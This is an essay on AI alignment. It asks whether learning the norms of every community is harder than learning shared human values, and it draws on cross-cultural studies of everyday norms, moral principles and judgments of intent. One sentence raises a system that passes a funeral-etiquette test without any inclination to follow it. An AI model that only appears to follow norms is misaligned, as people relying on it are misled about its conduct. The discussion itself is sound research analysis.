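# Whether learning many local norm systems is harder than learning shared human values

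## The argument, the reply, and what is being compared

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to. Some researchers would align a system with its user's intentions, others with human values more broadly, meaning what people care about whether or not anyone has asked for it. Aligning AI with human values has a reputation for being difficult. In the discussion of *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the post's author calls it "nigh impossible in the near term". One argument for aligning AI with the user's intentions instead is that this requires only the everyday norms of the user's own community, which people pick up all the time. The reply is that an AI serving everyone needs the norms of every community, and that these together may be harder to learn than any values humans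 share.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to plan the food, seating and music for a gathering of sixty people after her grandmother's funeral, and gives no further detail. A good plan has to meet expectations she would never think to type. Some belong to her community and perhaps few others. They determine whether meat or alcohol is served, whether men and women sit together, whether music comforts or insults the mourners, and how loudly people may grieve. Other expectations would hold almost anywhere. The food should not make the guests ill, nobody should mock the dead woman, and the assistant should not spend money the family has not agreed to spend.

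This sorting rests on common sense, not measurement, and some expectations are partly shared and partly local. Perhaps every community gives the chief mourners a good seat, for example, but communities differ over who the chief mourners are. Still, the local part seems large in the areas a funeral touches. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), norms of emotional expression, politeness and how people carry themselves differ widely between societies, so that a smile at a stranger seems warm in one place and rude or flirtatious in another.

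### The terms

Intent alignment means building an AI that tries to do what the person it works for wants, which is more than obeying instructions. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things an AI might align with: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and values. An assistant aligned only with the instruction could serve sixty identical sandwiches to a row of chairs and play whatever came first in its library. To align with the granddaughter's intention, it would have to work out what she took for granted.

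Value learning means inferring what people value from their behaviour, words or judgments so that an AI can act on it. A modest example is an assistant noticing that the granddaughter has turned down two caterers over the price. Ambitious value learning would teach an AI enough about human values to act well in any situation without further human guidance. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives a technical version in *What is ambitious value learning?*, in which the AI uses human behaviour to learn an explicit utility function, which assigns numerical scores to possible courses of events, and then maximises it. If the function captured what humans care about, the AI could do better for people than they could for themselves. Shah uses this method to define the behaviour we want, not to show how to compute it, and he allows it unlimited computing power and data. The designers may even put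 a person into simulated environments with false memories and record what she does. Even with these allowances, he thought the method hard to carry out and probably the wrong goal for the field.

A social norm is an informal, widely shared rule in a group about which behaviour is appropriate in which situation. Mourners who mostly like tea share a preference, but if they would take offence at beer, there is a norm against it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that preferences belong to individuals while a norm is a durable pattern in a group, so learning norms is a separate research programme from learning preferences. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, separates norms from values in slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023). He describes value alignment as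 keeping an agent from acting against human values, which in practice are often Western ones, and normative alignment as inclining an AI towards outputs that fit the expectations of a society and its culture.

A local norm system is all the norms that hold in one community, with the situations they apply to. The union of norm systems is the norms of all communities, each tagged with where it holds. Without the tags, the union would be useless because it contains both "offer the guests a drink" and "offer no guest a drink".

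### The argument from local norms

Set out in steps, the argument for the narrower target runs as follows.

1. People who ask for something leave most of what they want unsaid, and a competent helper fills the gap from the norms of their community.
2. People learn the norms of a community routinely, as children and again whenever they emigrate, marry or change jobs.
3. An AI can learn them too.
4. An AI that knows the user's local norms, and tries to do what she wants, has what it needs to serve her.
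5. So intent alignment escapes the problem of value learning.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make the same point about employment when they compare a request to an incomplete contract, whose gaps law and custom fill. They also supply some evidence for premise 2. In the developmental studies they cite, very young children spontaneously criticise a player who breaks the arbitrary rules of a game that is new to them, and at some point between the ages of two and three they understand that a rule can apply in one context and not in another.

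Shah made a version of the argument in a January 2019 post for the LessWrong sequence *Value Learning*. He started from the idea that an AI need not do exactly what people want, as long as it never fails so badly that people can't go on building better systems. He then split the learning problem into learning what to do and learning what not to do. He thought ordinary AI research would keep making progress on what to do, but that catastrophe happens when a system doesn't know what not to do. Norms supply much of that knowledge. For example, children learn not to litter, not to take other people's things, and what not to say in public.

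Learning norms should be easier than learning values because people learn the norms of their society rather well, yet have trouble saying what their values are, so far as they have any settled ones. Their success at learning norms shows that the problem can be solved. Researchers can also start now, because everyone can give examples of norms they follow and check a system against them. And people already use norms to handle the human version of the problem. When one person acts for another, both rely on an external system of norms that they share.

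Shah argued that following norms is easier than ambitious value learning, but explicitly did not compare it with other approaches such as corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown from people. He expected norm-following to avoid catastrophe while people stayed in charge and used AI systems as tools, but not to yield an AI aligned with human values. He saw two difficulties even with this limited goal. Nobody knows how to express norm-following as an optimisation problem, which is the form current methods require, and rapid technological change may call for norms that change just as rapidly. A reader objected that the norms of a large, old or internally diverse group vary across time and place, and that someone would have to model the group's boundaries before learning its norms. Shah agreed that a norm-learner must deal with this variation.

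This does not come close to establishing premise 5. Shah compared norm-following with a target he advised against, which is easy to beat, and he spoke of society's norms as if there were one society. His division of labour also fits the funeral badly. A system that had learned only what not to do would avoid serving spoiled fish or insulting the dead. But the granddaughter's request is nearly all about what to do, and many of the local norms it involves are positive, such as serving a particular dish, seating a particular uncle first, and playing the hymn everybody knows.

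Gabriel identified a weakness in premise 4. He argues that to grasp an intention, an AI may need a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture, institutions and practices that give words their implied meaning. This is compatible with the argument, but he adds that an AI may also need a robust grasp of preferences and values, sometimes because the intention refers to them directly, as when someone asks it to do what is best for everyone. If the granddaughter had asked for a gathering that was fair to both sides of a quarrelling family, no list of local customs would have been enough. Understanding intentions can therefore require understanding values, though perhaps only those of the people involved.

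One could also deny that an AI system should look to the user's community for its norms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that AI systems follow the norms appropriate to their social role, such as assistant. A human funeral planner's role norms include discretion and honesty about prices, and these vary less between clients than the funeral menu does. But part of the planner's role is to find out the family's customs, so relying on role norms narrows the problem of learning local norms without removing it.

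### The reply from the union

The reply grants the first two premises and asks how many communities the AI has to serve.

1. The AI serves everyone, and not one household or one country.
2. To do what a given user wants, it needs the norms of that user's community.
3. It therefore needs the union of all norm systems.
4. The union is larger than whatever norms or values all humans share.
5. So, for an AI that serves everyone, learning what intent alignment requires is harder than learning shared human values.

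No published work seems to put the reply in this form, but several come close. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield come closest when they call embedding the particular norms and values of a human community in an AI "as impossible a task as writing a complete contract". Their reason, which also underlies premise 4, is that norms vary greatly and depend deeply on context, and they apply it even to a single community. They do not draw the conclusion in premise 5. They want an AI that can read and predict how a community will respond, whatever the content of its norms, as a human newcomer does. Shah took them to mean that designers should not try to write the norms down, which still allows an AI to learn them, and their next paragraphs support his reading.

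*AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If humans are not aligned with one another at any level of organisation above the individual, aligning an AI with humans in general will be very hard. This argument is about conflict, whereas the reply is about how much there is to learn. An assistant that plans one funeral at a time can serve two communities with opposite rules on alcohol at funerals, as long as it knows both rules. The conflict matters when the deceased had relatives in both communities. *Intent alignment seems incoherent* raises the more radical doubt that even one person is a mess of competing urges. An AI trying to find "the intent" of a person or a group would then either extrapolate what they would want on reflection or find nothing coherent at all. If this is right, the narrower target is less narrow than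 it looked, whether the AI has one user or billions.

The work that takes the variety of norms most seriously, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), rejects the reply's opening premise. It argues that a single system that has to operate in every context will fall back on bland behaviour that suits the least forgiving setting, even if it has all the cognitive abilities that each context demands. The paper's remedy is an ecosystem of specialised systems whose norms the communities using them can shape. No single AI would then need the union, but all of it would still have to be taught. Somebody would have to teach each system its own community's norms, and teach every system separately whatever the communities have in common. Specialisation does change who does the teaching, and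 people who live by a set of norms are well placed to do it.

### Three readings of "shared human values"

Premise 4 of the reply compares the union with something, and it matters a good deal what that something is.

"Shared human values" may mean a core of norms or judgments found in every, or nearly every, community. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, concedes that universally consistent human values may not exist, but cites a study that identified ten values people recognise regardless of culture, language or location. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) proposes the doctrine of human rights as a promising basis across cultures. It also reports the standing objection that one society may properly consider lawful what another regards as a violation.

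Suppose the communities have norm systems N₁, N₂ and so on. A norm belongs to the core C if it appears in all of them, or in some high share of them, and to the union U if it appears in at least one. C is therefore a subset of U, and U is strictly larger if any community has a norm outside the core. This follows from the definitions, whatever the core contains, so it needs no anthropological evidence.

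By the same arithmetic, if the core holds only what appears in every community, it is also a subset of each community's norms. The rest of a community's norms are the local residual, which a learner must add to the core to get that community's norms right. Any community with customs of its own therefore has more norms than the core, so even an AI with one user has more to learn than the core, which neither side may want to accept. Local norms therefore looked easy because people can see others follow them and get corrected when they slip, not because there were few of them.

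On this reading, the dispute is meaningful only if it is about difficulty, and size is a poor guide to difficulty. A telephone directory is longer than most mathematical proofs, but much easier for a computer to process. The comparison is also odd because shared values and local norms do different jobs. An assistant that had learned only the core of shared values would know not to harm the mourners at a funeral, but not whether to hire a band. So even if the core proved easier to learn, that would not be a reason to teach an assistant only the core.

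"Shared human values" may instead mean common principles, such as care or reciprocity, that lead to different local norms in different circumstances. For example, one community honours the dead by keeping silent after a burial, and another by singing until morning. If every local norm followed from a few principles and facts about a community's history and surroundings, the union could be described briefly, even though listing all its norms would take a long time. An AI that had learned the principles and knew the facts could in theory work out the norms. The reply would then be much weaker, because the union would add little to the shared values.

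Leibo and colleagues doubt that the derivation works. They borrow the political philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between thin morality, the abstract principles that might apply anywhere, and thick morality, the detailed code of a particular community, and hold that the thick kind can't be reduced to the thin without losing much of its meaning. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) also argues that norms inherit the arbitrariness of the conventions they grow out of, and need be neither fair nor efficient, although some are probably not arbitrary. *Silly Rules* offers a formal model of why groups might keep pointless rules. Its groups depend on members volunteering to punish offenders, and where silly rules impose no burden, groups with more of them earn higher payoffs, because the rules help members tell whether the group's order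 is holding. If the colour of mourners' clothes is a rule of this kind, respect for the dead does not predict it, so an AI has to be told. The model does not answer the empirical question of how much of a typical norm system is silly in this sense.

Finally, the phrase may mean reflective values, meaning what people would value after full information and careful thought. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described in 2004 as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", with further conditions. Comparing sizes makes little sense here, because nobody can list or observe reflective values. What people do and what they scold each other for at least provide evidence about the union, so the larger body of knowledge could be easier to acquire.

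It is also unclear whether there are shared human values to learn. Leibo and colleagues trace the hope that there are to what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people would agree under ideal conditions, and they point to disagreements that persist through more education, information and time to think. In the LessWrong discussion of *Societal and technological progress*, one commenter adds that any practical attempt to extrapolate human wishes starts from some particular culture's idea of what counts as coherent. Even one person's values might not converge. Shah, answering comments on his definition of ambitious value learning, broadly agreed that a person's reflective goals could depend on which of two convincing moral arguments they happened to hear. Another participant, though, hoped that his considered values would still cluster around what he now holds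 most important. Neither offered data, and it is hard to say what data would settle the question.

### What "harder" can mean

The reply concerns the size of what has to be learned. The fair measure of size is the length of the shortest adequate description, not the number of norms, since a thousand norms that follow from one rule and a table of facts can be described briefly.

Difficulty also depends on how many examples a learner needs and whether anyone has recorded them. A small community's unrecorded funeral customs add almost nothing to the size of the union but may be the hardest part of it to learn. Records also go out of date. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, start from the premise that values and preferences change with time, culture and context, and warn that alignment which does not adapt risks locking in current values.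 Hadfield, in *Alignment is social*, also wants AI systems to keep up with changes in human norms, and thinks static documents such as constitutions are insufficient. Change makes both local norms and shared values harder to learn, and it is not obvious which of them changes faster.

Another difficulty is finding out which norms apply. An assistant that knows every funeral custom still needs to know whose funeral it is planning. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) gives the example of a film director working on a horror movie and a parent worried about a child, who need different answers to the same question about violent content. Leibo and colleagues treat this as a problem of data as much as of reasoning, since a model that receives only a line of text cannot tell a quiet library from a casino. *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez, 2025) proposes that developers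 ask people which cultural values matter for a given system, instead of giving it values from standard surveys. This difficulty falls almost entirely on the union, because a core that holds everywhere can be applied without knowing who is asking.

Steering cost is the effort of making an AI want to follow a set of norms, as opposed to making it know them. For example, a system could score perfectly on a test of funeral etiquette and have no inclination to follow it. This gap between following norms and only appearing to follow them comes up in an exchange with the researcher Steven Byrnes under *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*.

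The last difficulty is extending norms to new cases. Suppose a cousin wants to play a computer-generated speech in the grandmother's voice, made from old recordings. Her community has no norm about this, and very likely no community has a settled one. The assistant must go beyond what it has learned. The researcher Stuart Armstrong objects that it cannot do so safely without human values, because words such as "dangerous" only have a meaning in terms of those values. In the discussion of *General alignment plus human values, or alignment via human values?*, Shah replies that any realistic safe AI will contain some information about human values, but that this is a weak conclusion, since GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already contained a great deal.

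## Measuring how much of human norms is shared and how much is local

We can partly measure how large the shared core is and how much a learner must add to it for one community. The most extensive evidence on everyday behaviour comes from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies between July 2023 and May 2024. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) describes the study. In a Mälardalen University news release, *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms*, lead author Kimmo Eriksson says the team found the opposite of the enormous cultural differences one might expect.

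### Ninety societies, one questionnaire

Participants rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in 10 situations, on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. The behaviours were arguing, laughing, cursing, kissing, crying, singing, talking, flirting, listening to headphones, reading a newspaper, bargaining, eating, resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone. The situations were a funeral, a library, a workplace, a job interview, a restaurant, a public park, a city pavement, a bus, a cinema and a party. Each participant rated a random subset of the 150 combinations, to avoid fatigue. A society's norm for a combination, such as crying on a bus, is the average rating its participants gave, typically from about 54 people, with a minimum of one.

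The researchers registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Their main figures are based on the 17,288 people in 71 societies who answered by the planned deadline, and the full sample gives similar results.

People in different societies rank the 150 combinations in much the same order. Nearly everywhere, they think it wrong to listen to headphones at a funeral but fine while walking down the street. The researchers conclude that norms vary far more between situations than between societies, and that someone who moves abroad will probably find that people there judge everyday acts much as people at home do. The similar order is also their most reliable finding, because if people in one country tend to give high ratings, every act there scores higher but the order stays the same.

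The researchers also asked participants whether someone who objected to a given act would mainly find it vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. Participants could also answer that nobody would object, or name another problem. The researchers then split the societies into two halves, those with more and those with less individualistic moral values, and compared their answers across the 150 combinations. The two halves agreed closely, with correlations of 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lacking sense. Both considered kissing at a job interview vulgar, laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the cinema senseless.

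These correlations compare two large pools of people rather than individual societies. Each combination received about 326 answers to this question across all 90 societies, an average of fewer than four per society. If people in one country found bargaining offensive for a local reason, their answers would barely affect the pooled result. The figures are therefore good evidence that traditional and individualistic societies do not differ as blocs in how they interpret the same acts, but much weaker evidence that every society interprets them alike.

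The three concerns also predict the worldwide norms. Behaviours that more people called vulgar or inconsiderate had lower ratings overall (r = −0.85 across the 15 behaviours), and the differences between situations followed inconsiderateness and lack of sense even more closely (r = −0.95 across the 150 combinations). This gives some hope of deriving norms from a few common principles, but a learner who knows that inconsiderate acts are wrong must still find out which acts are inconsiderate, and where. This is easy for vulgarity, because the behaviour itself accounts for 91% of the variation. It accounts for only 40% of the variation in inconsiderateness and 21% in lack of sense. For example, a learner has to know something about libraries and parks to see why laughter disturbs people in a library but hardly anyone in a park.

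### What one dimension of values predicts

To explain the remaining differences, the researchers measured what they call individualistic morality. They gave participants nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Choosing disloyalty puts care for individuals above group bonds, and a society scores high if many of its members answer this way. Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden.

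This single score predicts how permissive a society is overall, with more individualistic societies being more permissive. It accounts for 57% of the variation in the average rating across the 71 societies (R² = 0.57). The relationship holds after adjusting for national income and for how close the societies are geographically and linguistically. A learner could apparently replace a good part of a country's local residual with this one number.

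The 57% applies only to the overall level, averaged over all the behaviours and situations, and the remaining 43% of the variation in that level is unexplained. The score is far less informative about particular behaviours. Individualistic societies are somewhat more lenient towards vulgar acts than their overall level would suggest, and somewhat stricter towards inconsiderate or odd ones. The standardised effects of these adjustments are between 0.02 and 0.06, compared with 0.13 for the overall level. The analysis can reliably detect such small effects because it uses more than half a million ratings. An assistant that knew the grandmother's family came from a less individualistic society could expect slightly stricter norms at her funeral, particularly about anything coarse, but it would not know whether the mourners should sing.

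Differences in the overall level also matter more than their size suggests. The researchers estimate that the distance between Ethiopia and Sweden on the value scale corresponds to about 0.9 of a step on the six-point rating scale. But an assistant has to decide whether to do a thing or leave it, and many acts must lie near the line between acceptable and unacceptable. An act that is just about appropriate in a permissive country can be inappropriate in a strict one, even if it has the same place in both rankings. People in two countries can therefore agree almost perfectly on the ranking and still disagree on a fair number of practical questions. However, the overall level is also the finding most vulnerable to national differences in how people answer questionnaires.

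### What changed in twenty years

Twelve of the behaviours and all the situations come from an earlier survey, for which the psychologist Michele Gelfand and colleagues collected data between 2000 and 2003. Eriksson and colleagues could therefore compare answers from the two surveys in 22 societies for the main analysis, and in 26 when they included the late data. People mostly still consider the same things inappropriate as they did twenty years ago, and average permissiveness rose by only 0.03 of a step.

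A few behaviours moved more. Crying gained 0.56 of a step and became more acceptable in all 22 societies. Listening to headphones gained 0.48 and became more acceptable in 21. Eating gained 0.28 and reading a newspaper gained 0.20. Flirting lost 0.34 of a step and became more acceptable in only four societies, while arguing lost 0.31 and became more acceptable in three. The researchers had expected norms about vulgar behaviour to relax as societies grew more individualistic, but these norms became stricter. They suggest that people may have become more sensitive to offending others, even where they themselves disapprove less.

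A change in norms is easy to learn when it goes in the same direction nearly everywhere. An AI relying on twenty-year-old ratings would be too strict about crying in every one of these societies, and a single correction would help in all of them. Talking, bargaining and kissing show no common trend. Their average ratings hardly moved, but the change varied between societies with a standard deviation of 0.31 to 0.37 of a step, as these acts became more acceptable in some countries and less in others. These differences may be local changes that cancel out in the average, or they may only reflect the different people who happened to answer each survey. Two surveys twenty years apart aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

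### What a common grid leaves out

The researchers used convenience samples, recruiting participants through email, social media and survey companies. Almost everyone answered online. The average age was 27, at least 55% were students, and the student status of another 21.5% was unknown. The researchers acknowledge the limits of these samples but offer some reassuring evidence. Participants' views on matters such as divorce and abortion correlated with those in representative national surveys (r = 0.72), as did the strength of their religious belief (r = 0.81). Students and other participants also hardly differed in individualistic morality.

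These checks concern values, though, not norms about funerals or buses. Students in Lagos and Lima may well share more everyday norms with each other than their grandparents do, in which case the survey overstates how much is shared. The societies in the survey are also usually whole countries, and a national average can hide the community norm that an assistant needs to plan a funeral. If half the communities in a country sing at funerals and half forbid it, the average falls near the middle of the scale, as it would if everyone were lukewarm about singing.

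The grid of behaviours and situations is a more serious limit for the present question. Ratings are comparable only if everyone rates the same things, so every item has to make sense in every society. The researchers asked their local collaborators to report any behaviour or situation that would not be relevant in their society. This check can catch items that are foreign to a society, but it doesn't add the norms that exist only there.

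The grid includes eating and talking but not what people eat or whom they talk to, so it misses food taboos and rules about avoiding relatives. A clan might forbid its members to eat a certain bird and forbid a man to speak to his wife's mother, yet its ratings could match the world average in every cell. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even when the couple did not know they were related. They also hold the whole community responsible for repairing the damage, an obligation that ratings of kissing in a park would not reveal.

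Some of the strictest norms may also be missing because the researchers dropped items to satisfy local ethics reviewers. In Saudi Arabia they dropped the items about kissing, and in Kuwait those about kissing and flirting. Many local norms also concern who may do what in front of whom. The researchers asked how answers change with the people involved, such as the gender of the person acting, but kept those results for a later report, and they did not study hierarchical settings.

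So the granddaughter's assistant would learn from the survey roughly how people in her country feel about eating, crying and singing at a funeral. It would not learn which dishes to serve, which uncle sits at the front, or which hymn to play, and those were the things she left unsaid. Eriksson and colleagues measured how much people agree about items chosen so that everyone could judge them. This fairly tests whether societies treat common situations alike, but it cannot show what proportion of all norms is shared.

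### Principles in the ethnographic record

Anthropologists' descriptions are not limited in the same way, because ethnographers record whatever the people of a place care about. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched such descriptions for shared moral principles. They started from the theory of morality-as-cooperation, which holds that morals are solutions to recurring problems of living together. Game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do, distinguishes several such problems. From these they derived seven kinds of behaviour that the theory predicts people everywhere will regard as good: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting what others already possess.

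Curry and colleagues tested the prediction on 60 societies from a large archive of ethnographies. The archive's compilers had chosen the 60 to represent all regions of the world, and required each to have at least 1,200 pages of reliable material and a trained ethnographer who had lived there for more than a year. Curry and colleagues extracted 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009. Two of them read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then did the same for the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

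People approved of the behaviour in 961 of the 962 observations. The exception was among the Chuuk of the Pacific, who could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed that he was not afraid. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk describe respect for property as good. In the table, agreement is how closely the independent reader's judgements matched those of the first two readers before they talked, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

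| Behaviour | Paragraphs approving | Societies, out of 60 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 (one against) | 54 | 0.75 |
| Helping kin | 214 | 47 | 0.52 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 | 0.47 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 43 | 0.66 |
| Deferring to superiors | 133 | 35 | 0.56 |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 | 0.65 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 | 0.14 |

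The score of 961 out of 962 therefore means that where ethnographers recorded a moral view of these behaviours, it was almost always favourable. They recorded an average of only 4.4 of the seven behaviours per society, and the division of disputed resources in only nine societies. Curry and colleagues attribute much of this to gaps in the record, since they found more of the seven in societies about which the archive holds more paragraphs (r = 0.43). That is plausible, but the claim of universality then depends partly on assumptions about what ethnographers did not record. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, criticises databases coded from ethnographies because they tend to have systematic gaps and unrepresentative samples of cultures. This criticism also applies here. Curry and colleagues concede that societies outside their 60 might provide counterexamples,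 and propose testing the theory on the archive's full set of about 200 cultures.

The coding rules were also generous. For example, they counted the mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as moral approval. They also counted adopting local conventions as a form of helping one's group, and using the appropriate forms of address and etiquette as a form of deferring to superiors. In these cases, the universal principle amounts to an instruction to follow the local norms. An AI that had learned it would know to greet the grandmother's brother properly, but would still have to learn which greeting is proper there.

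Several scholars published criticisms alongside the paper. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued that morality covers more than cooperation, since people everywhere also care about sex and about what happens to the bodies of the dead. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a later review, similarly objects that the theory neglects disgust and purity. Curry and colleagues answered that disgust becomes a moral matter when it helps solve a problem of cooperation, as when a corpse might spread disease. They accepted that researchers still understand sexual morality poorly and that the theory might not explain everything.

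Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban objected that many norms have nothing to do with cooperation, such as India's ban on killing or eating cows. They also described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The harder worker thought it fairer to divide the reward according to the work, while the other thought it fairer to divide it equally. Both believed in fairness, but that was not enough to determine how to divide the reward. The philosopher David Wong raised the same difficulty for conflicts between principles. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. The list of seven includes both family loyalty and respect for property, but no rule for choosing between them.

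Curry and colleagues had noticed such differences themselves. In some of the societies they studied, family seemed to come before the group, and in others the group came before family. The duty to take revenge was overwhelming in some societies but gave way to keeping the peace in others. Who could own what also varied considerably. But the researchers recorded only whether a principle was present, so they could not measure how strongly people held it or how they ranked it against the others. They show that people in very different societies approve of the same few things. An AI would also need to know how each society ranks those things, and judging by these impressions, the rankings are at least partly local.

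### Intentions and blame in ten societies

People in all societies can also share a principle but apply it differently. In most industrial societies, people think someone who takes another person's bag by mistake deserves less blame than a thief, and psychologists have often assumed that people everywhere reason this way. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested this assumption with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and the other two were Western, Los Angeles and rural Storozhnitsa.

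Each participant heard four short stories in which someone struck another person, poisoned a village well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the character acted deliberately or had a motive, and in others he acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. Participants then judged how bad the act was, whether the character deserved punishment, and what others would think of him. Across all the societies, intent raised the odds of a judgment one step harsher on the five-point scale about fivefold.

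The effect of intent varied considerably between places. It was largest in the two Western communities, while in two of the small-scale ones, the Fijian island of Yasawa and the Himba of southern Africa, the researchers found no significant effect. It also varied with the type of wrongdoing. Intent multiplied the odds by 20 for theft and by 7 for poisoning, but by only 1.5 for breaking a food taboo, which was just short of statistical significance. Societies differed most over the role of intent in theft and hardly at all over its role in the food taboo. In the previous study, Curry and colleagues found respect for property more often than any other principle. So people may agree almost everywhere that stealing is wrong but disagree about whether someone who took the wrong bag by mistake has stolen it.

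These results are compatible with a shared tendency that varies in strength. The model's estimate of how much societies differ implies that intent would multiply the odds by roughly 2 to 14 in most of them, so it would matter somewhat nearly everywhere. The samples are also small. Each society had about 32 people, and only about eight of them heard any one of the 16 versions of the stories, so a real effect could easily go undetected.

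The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that the numbers could be compared. In a 2016 blog post, *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, he argued that terms such as "bad person" and "punishment" may not have close enough equivalents in ten languages. The Yasawans had judged every act equally mildly, from theft to poisoning, but they may have thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale each time. The theft in the story also took place between strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know one another, and other research had found that they consider it more acceptable to steal from tourist resorts than from fellow villagers. Sperber wanted anthropologists to find out how people in each place understand such questions before designing experiments.

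Clark Barrett replied that the team had knowingly chosen breadth over depth. He conceded that "some, much, or all of the variance" might come from differences in how people interpreted the stories. Another commenter, Thom Scott-Phillips, asked what then justified the paper's headline conclusion that moral judgment itself varies. Barrett's concession does weaken that conclusion. But whether people have different morals or understand the same situation differently matters less for an AI that has to act among them, since it has to learn the difference either way. If they only misunderstood the questionnaire, though, there may be no difference to learn.

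Later work suggests that the Yasawa result reflects a real difference. The review *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes a study in which McNamara and colleagues compared indigenous Yasawans with Fijians of Indian descent and with North Americans. The Yasawans judged accidental harm more severely than either other group. Prompting participants to think about a character's thoughts also changed the Yasawans' judgments more, perhaps because they do not normally attend to thoughts when they judge an act. Barrett and colleagues had mentioned that societies in this part of the Pacific have norms against speculating about other people's reasons. If those norms explain the difference, a local norm about discussing minds alters how people apply a principle they may share with everyone else.

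Astuti and Bloch reach a compatible conclusion from Madagascar, where people seem to ignore intention when they respond to incest. Yet they understand that intention matters when they discuss other wrongs, and even when they discuss incest. Astuti and Bloch think the Malagasy are considering both who is to blame and what such an act means for society. An outsider who saw only the punishment could easily conclude, wrongly, that they have no concept of an innocent mistake.

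### What can be said about the ratio

None of these studies gives a single ratio of shared to local norms, which would require a count of all norms. For everyday behaviour in the kinds of public place that most countries have, the shared part is clearly larger. An AI that knew only the worldwide averages would put acts in mostly the right order, and adjusting for each society's general strictness would remove some of the remaining error. The survey doesn't show how much is shared among norms about particular foods, relatives, rituals and ranks, because it could include only norms that people in 90 societies were able to judge.

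The shared part looks even larger for moral principles, if one counts only which principles societies endorse. Where ethnographers recorded a moral view of the seven cooperative behaviours, it was almost always approval. But nobody knows how much of morality the seven cover. Societies also seem to differ in how they rank the principles, whom and what they apply them to, and how much weight they give to intentions, and no one has measured these differences well enough to compare them with the agreement. The evidence for variation comes from smaller and more disputed studies than the evidence for agreement, which may be as much because local differences are hard to measure as because they are small.

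Both sides of the dispute can therefore claim some support. Someone who thinks human communities have a great deal in common can cite more than 800,000 ratings from 90 societies. The opposing argument, based on the union of local norms, relies mostly on norms that the grid left out. Its strength depends on how many of those norms there are and how well a learner could predict them from what it already knows.

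## Working out how large the union of norm systems is

A simple sum takes account of both the number of local norms and how predictable they are:

size of the union = shared part + sum of the local residuals

If S is the shared part, N₁ to Nₙ are the norm systems of n communities, and L is length, then

L(U) = L(S) + L(N₁ | S) + L(N₂ | S) + … + L(Nₙ | S)

where the vertical bar means "given".

L stands for description length, the length of the shortest message from which someone could reconstruct a thing exactly. A row of a thousand sevens has a short description, such as "write 7 a thousand times". A thousand digits from a lottery machine can hardly be described more briefly than by listing them all.

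The shared part S contains the norms found everywhere and any pattern in how communities differ. For example, if societies that frown on eating in public also tend to frown on laughing in public, recording this pattern once in S saves space in every residual. If the residuals still share patterns that S has missed, the sum overstates the size of the union.

Premise 4 of the reply, that the union is larger than what everyone shares, also holds for description length. Anyone who has the tagged union can find the core by checking which norms appear in every community, so the union's description can't be shorter than the core's, apart from the line or two needed to explain the check. It is longer if any community has a norm that does not follow from the core, and how much longer depends on the patterns in the norms.

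### An illustration with 90 societies

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 90 societies each have a settled judgment on each of the same 1,000 acts, expressed as a single number. If their judgments have nothing in common, a learner needs 90 separate tables, or 90,000 numbers.

Now suppose the societies differ along only ten dimensions, such as general strictness, deference to elders and separation of the sexes. Recording the average judgment on each act takes 1,000 numbers. Recording how far each judgment shifts when a society scores one point higher on a dimension takes another 1,000 numbers per dimension, or 10,000 in all. Ten scores for each of the 90 societies add 900, which brings the total to 11,900. To find out what a society thinks of singing at funerals, the learner multiplies each of the society's scores by the matching shift for that act and adds the results to the act's average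 judgment. If one dimension were enough, the total would be 1,000 + 1,000 + 90 = 2,090.

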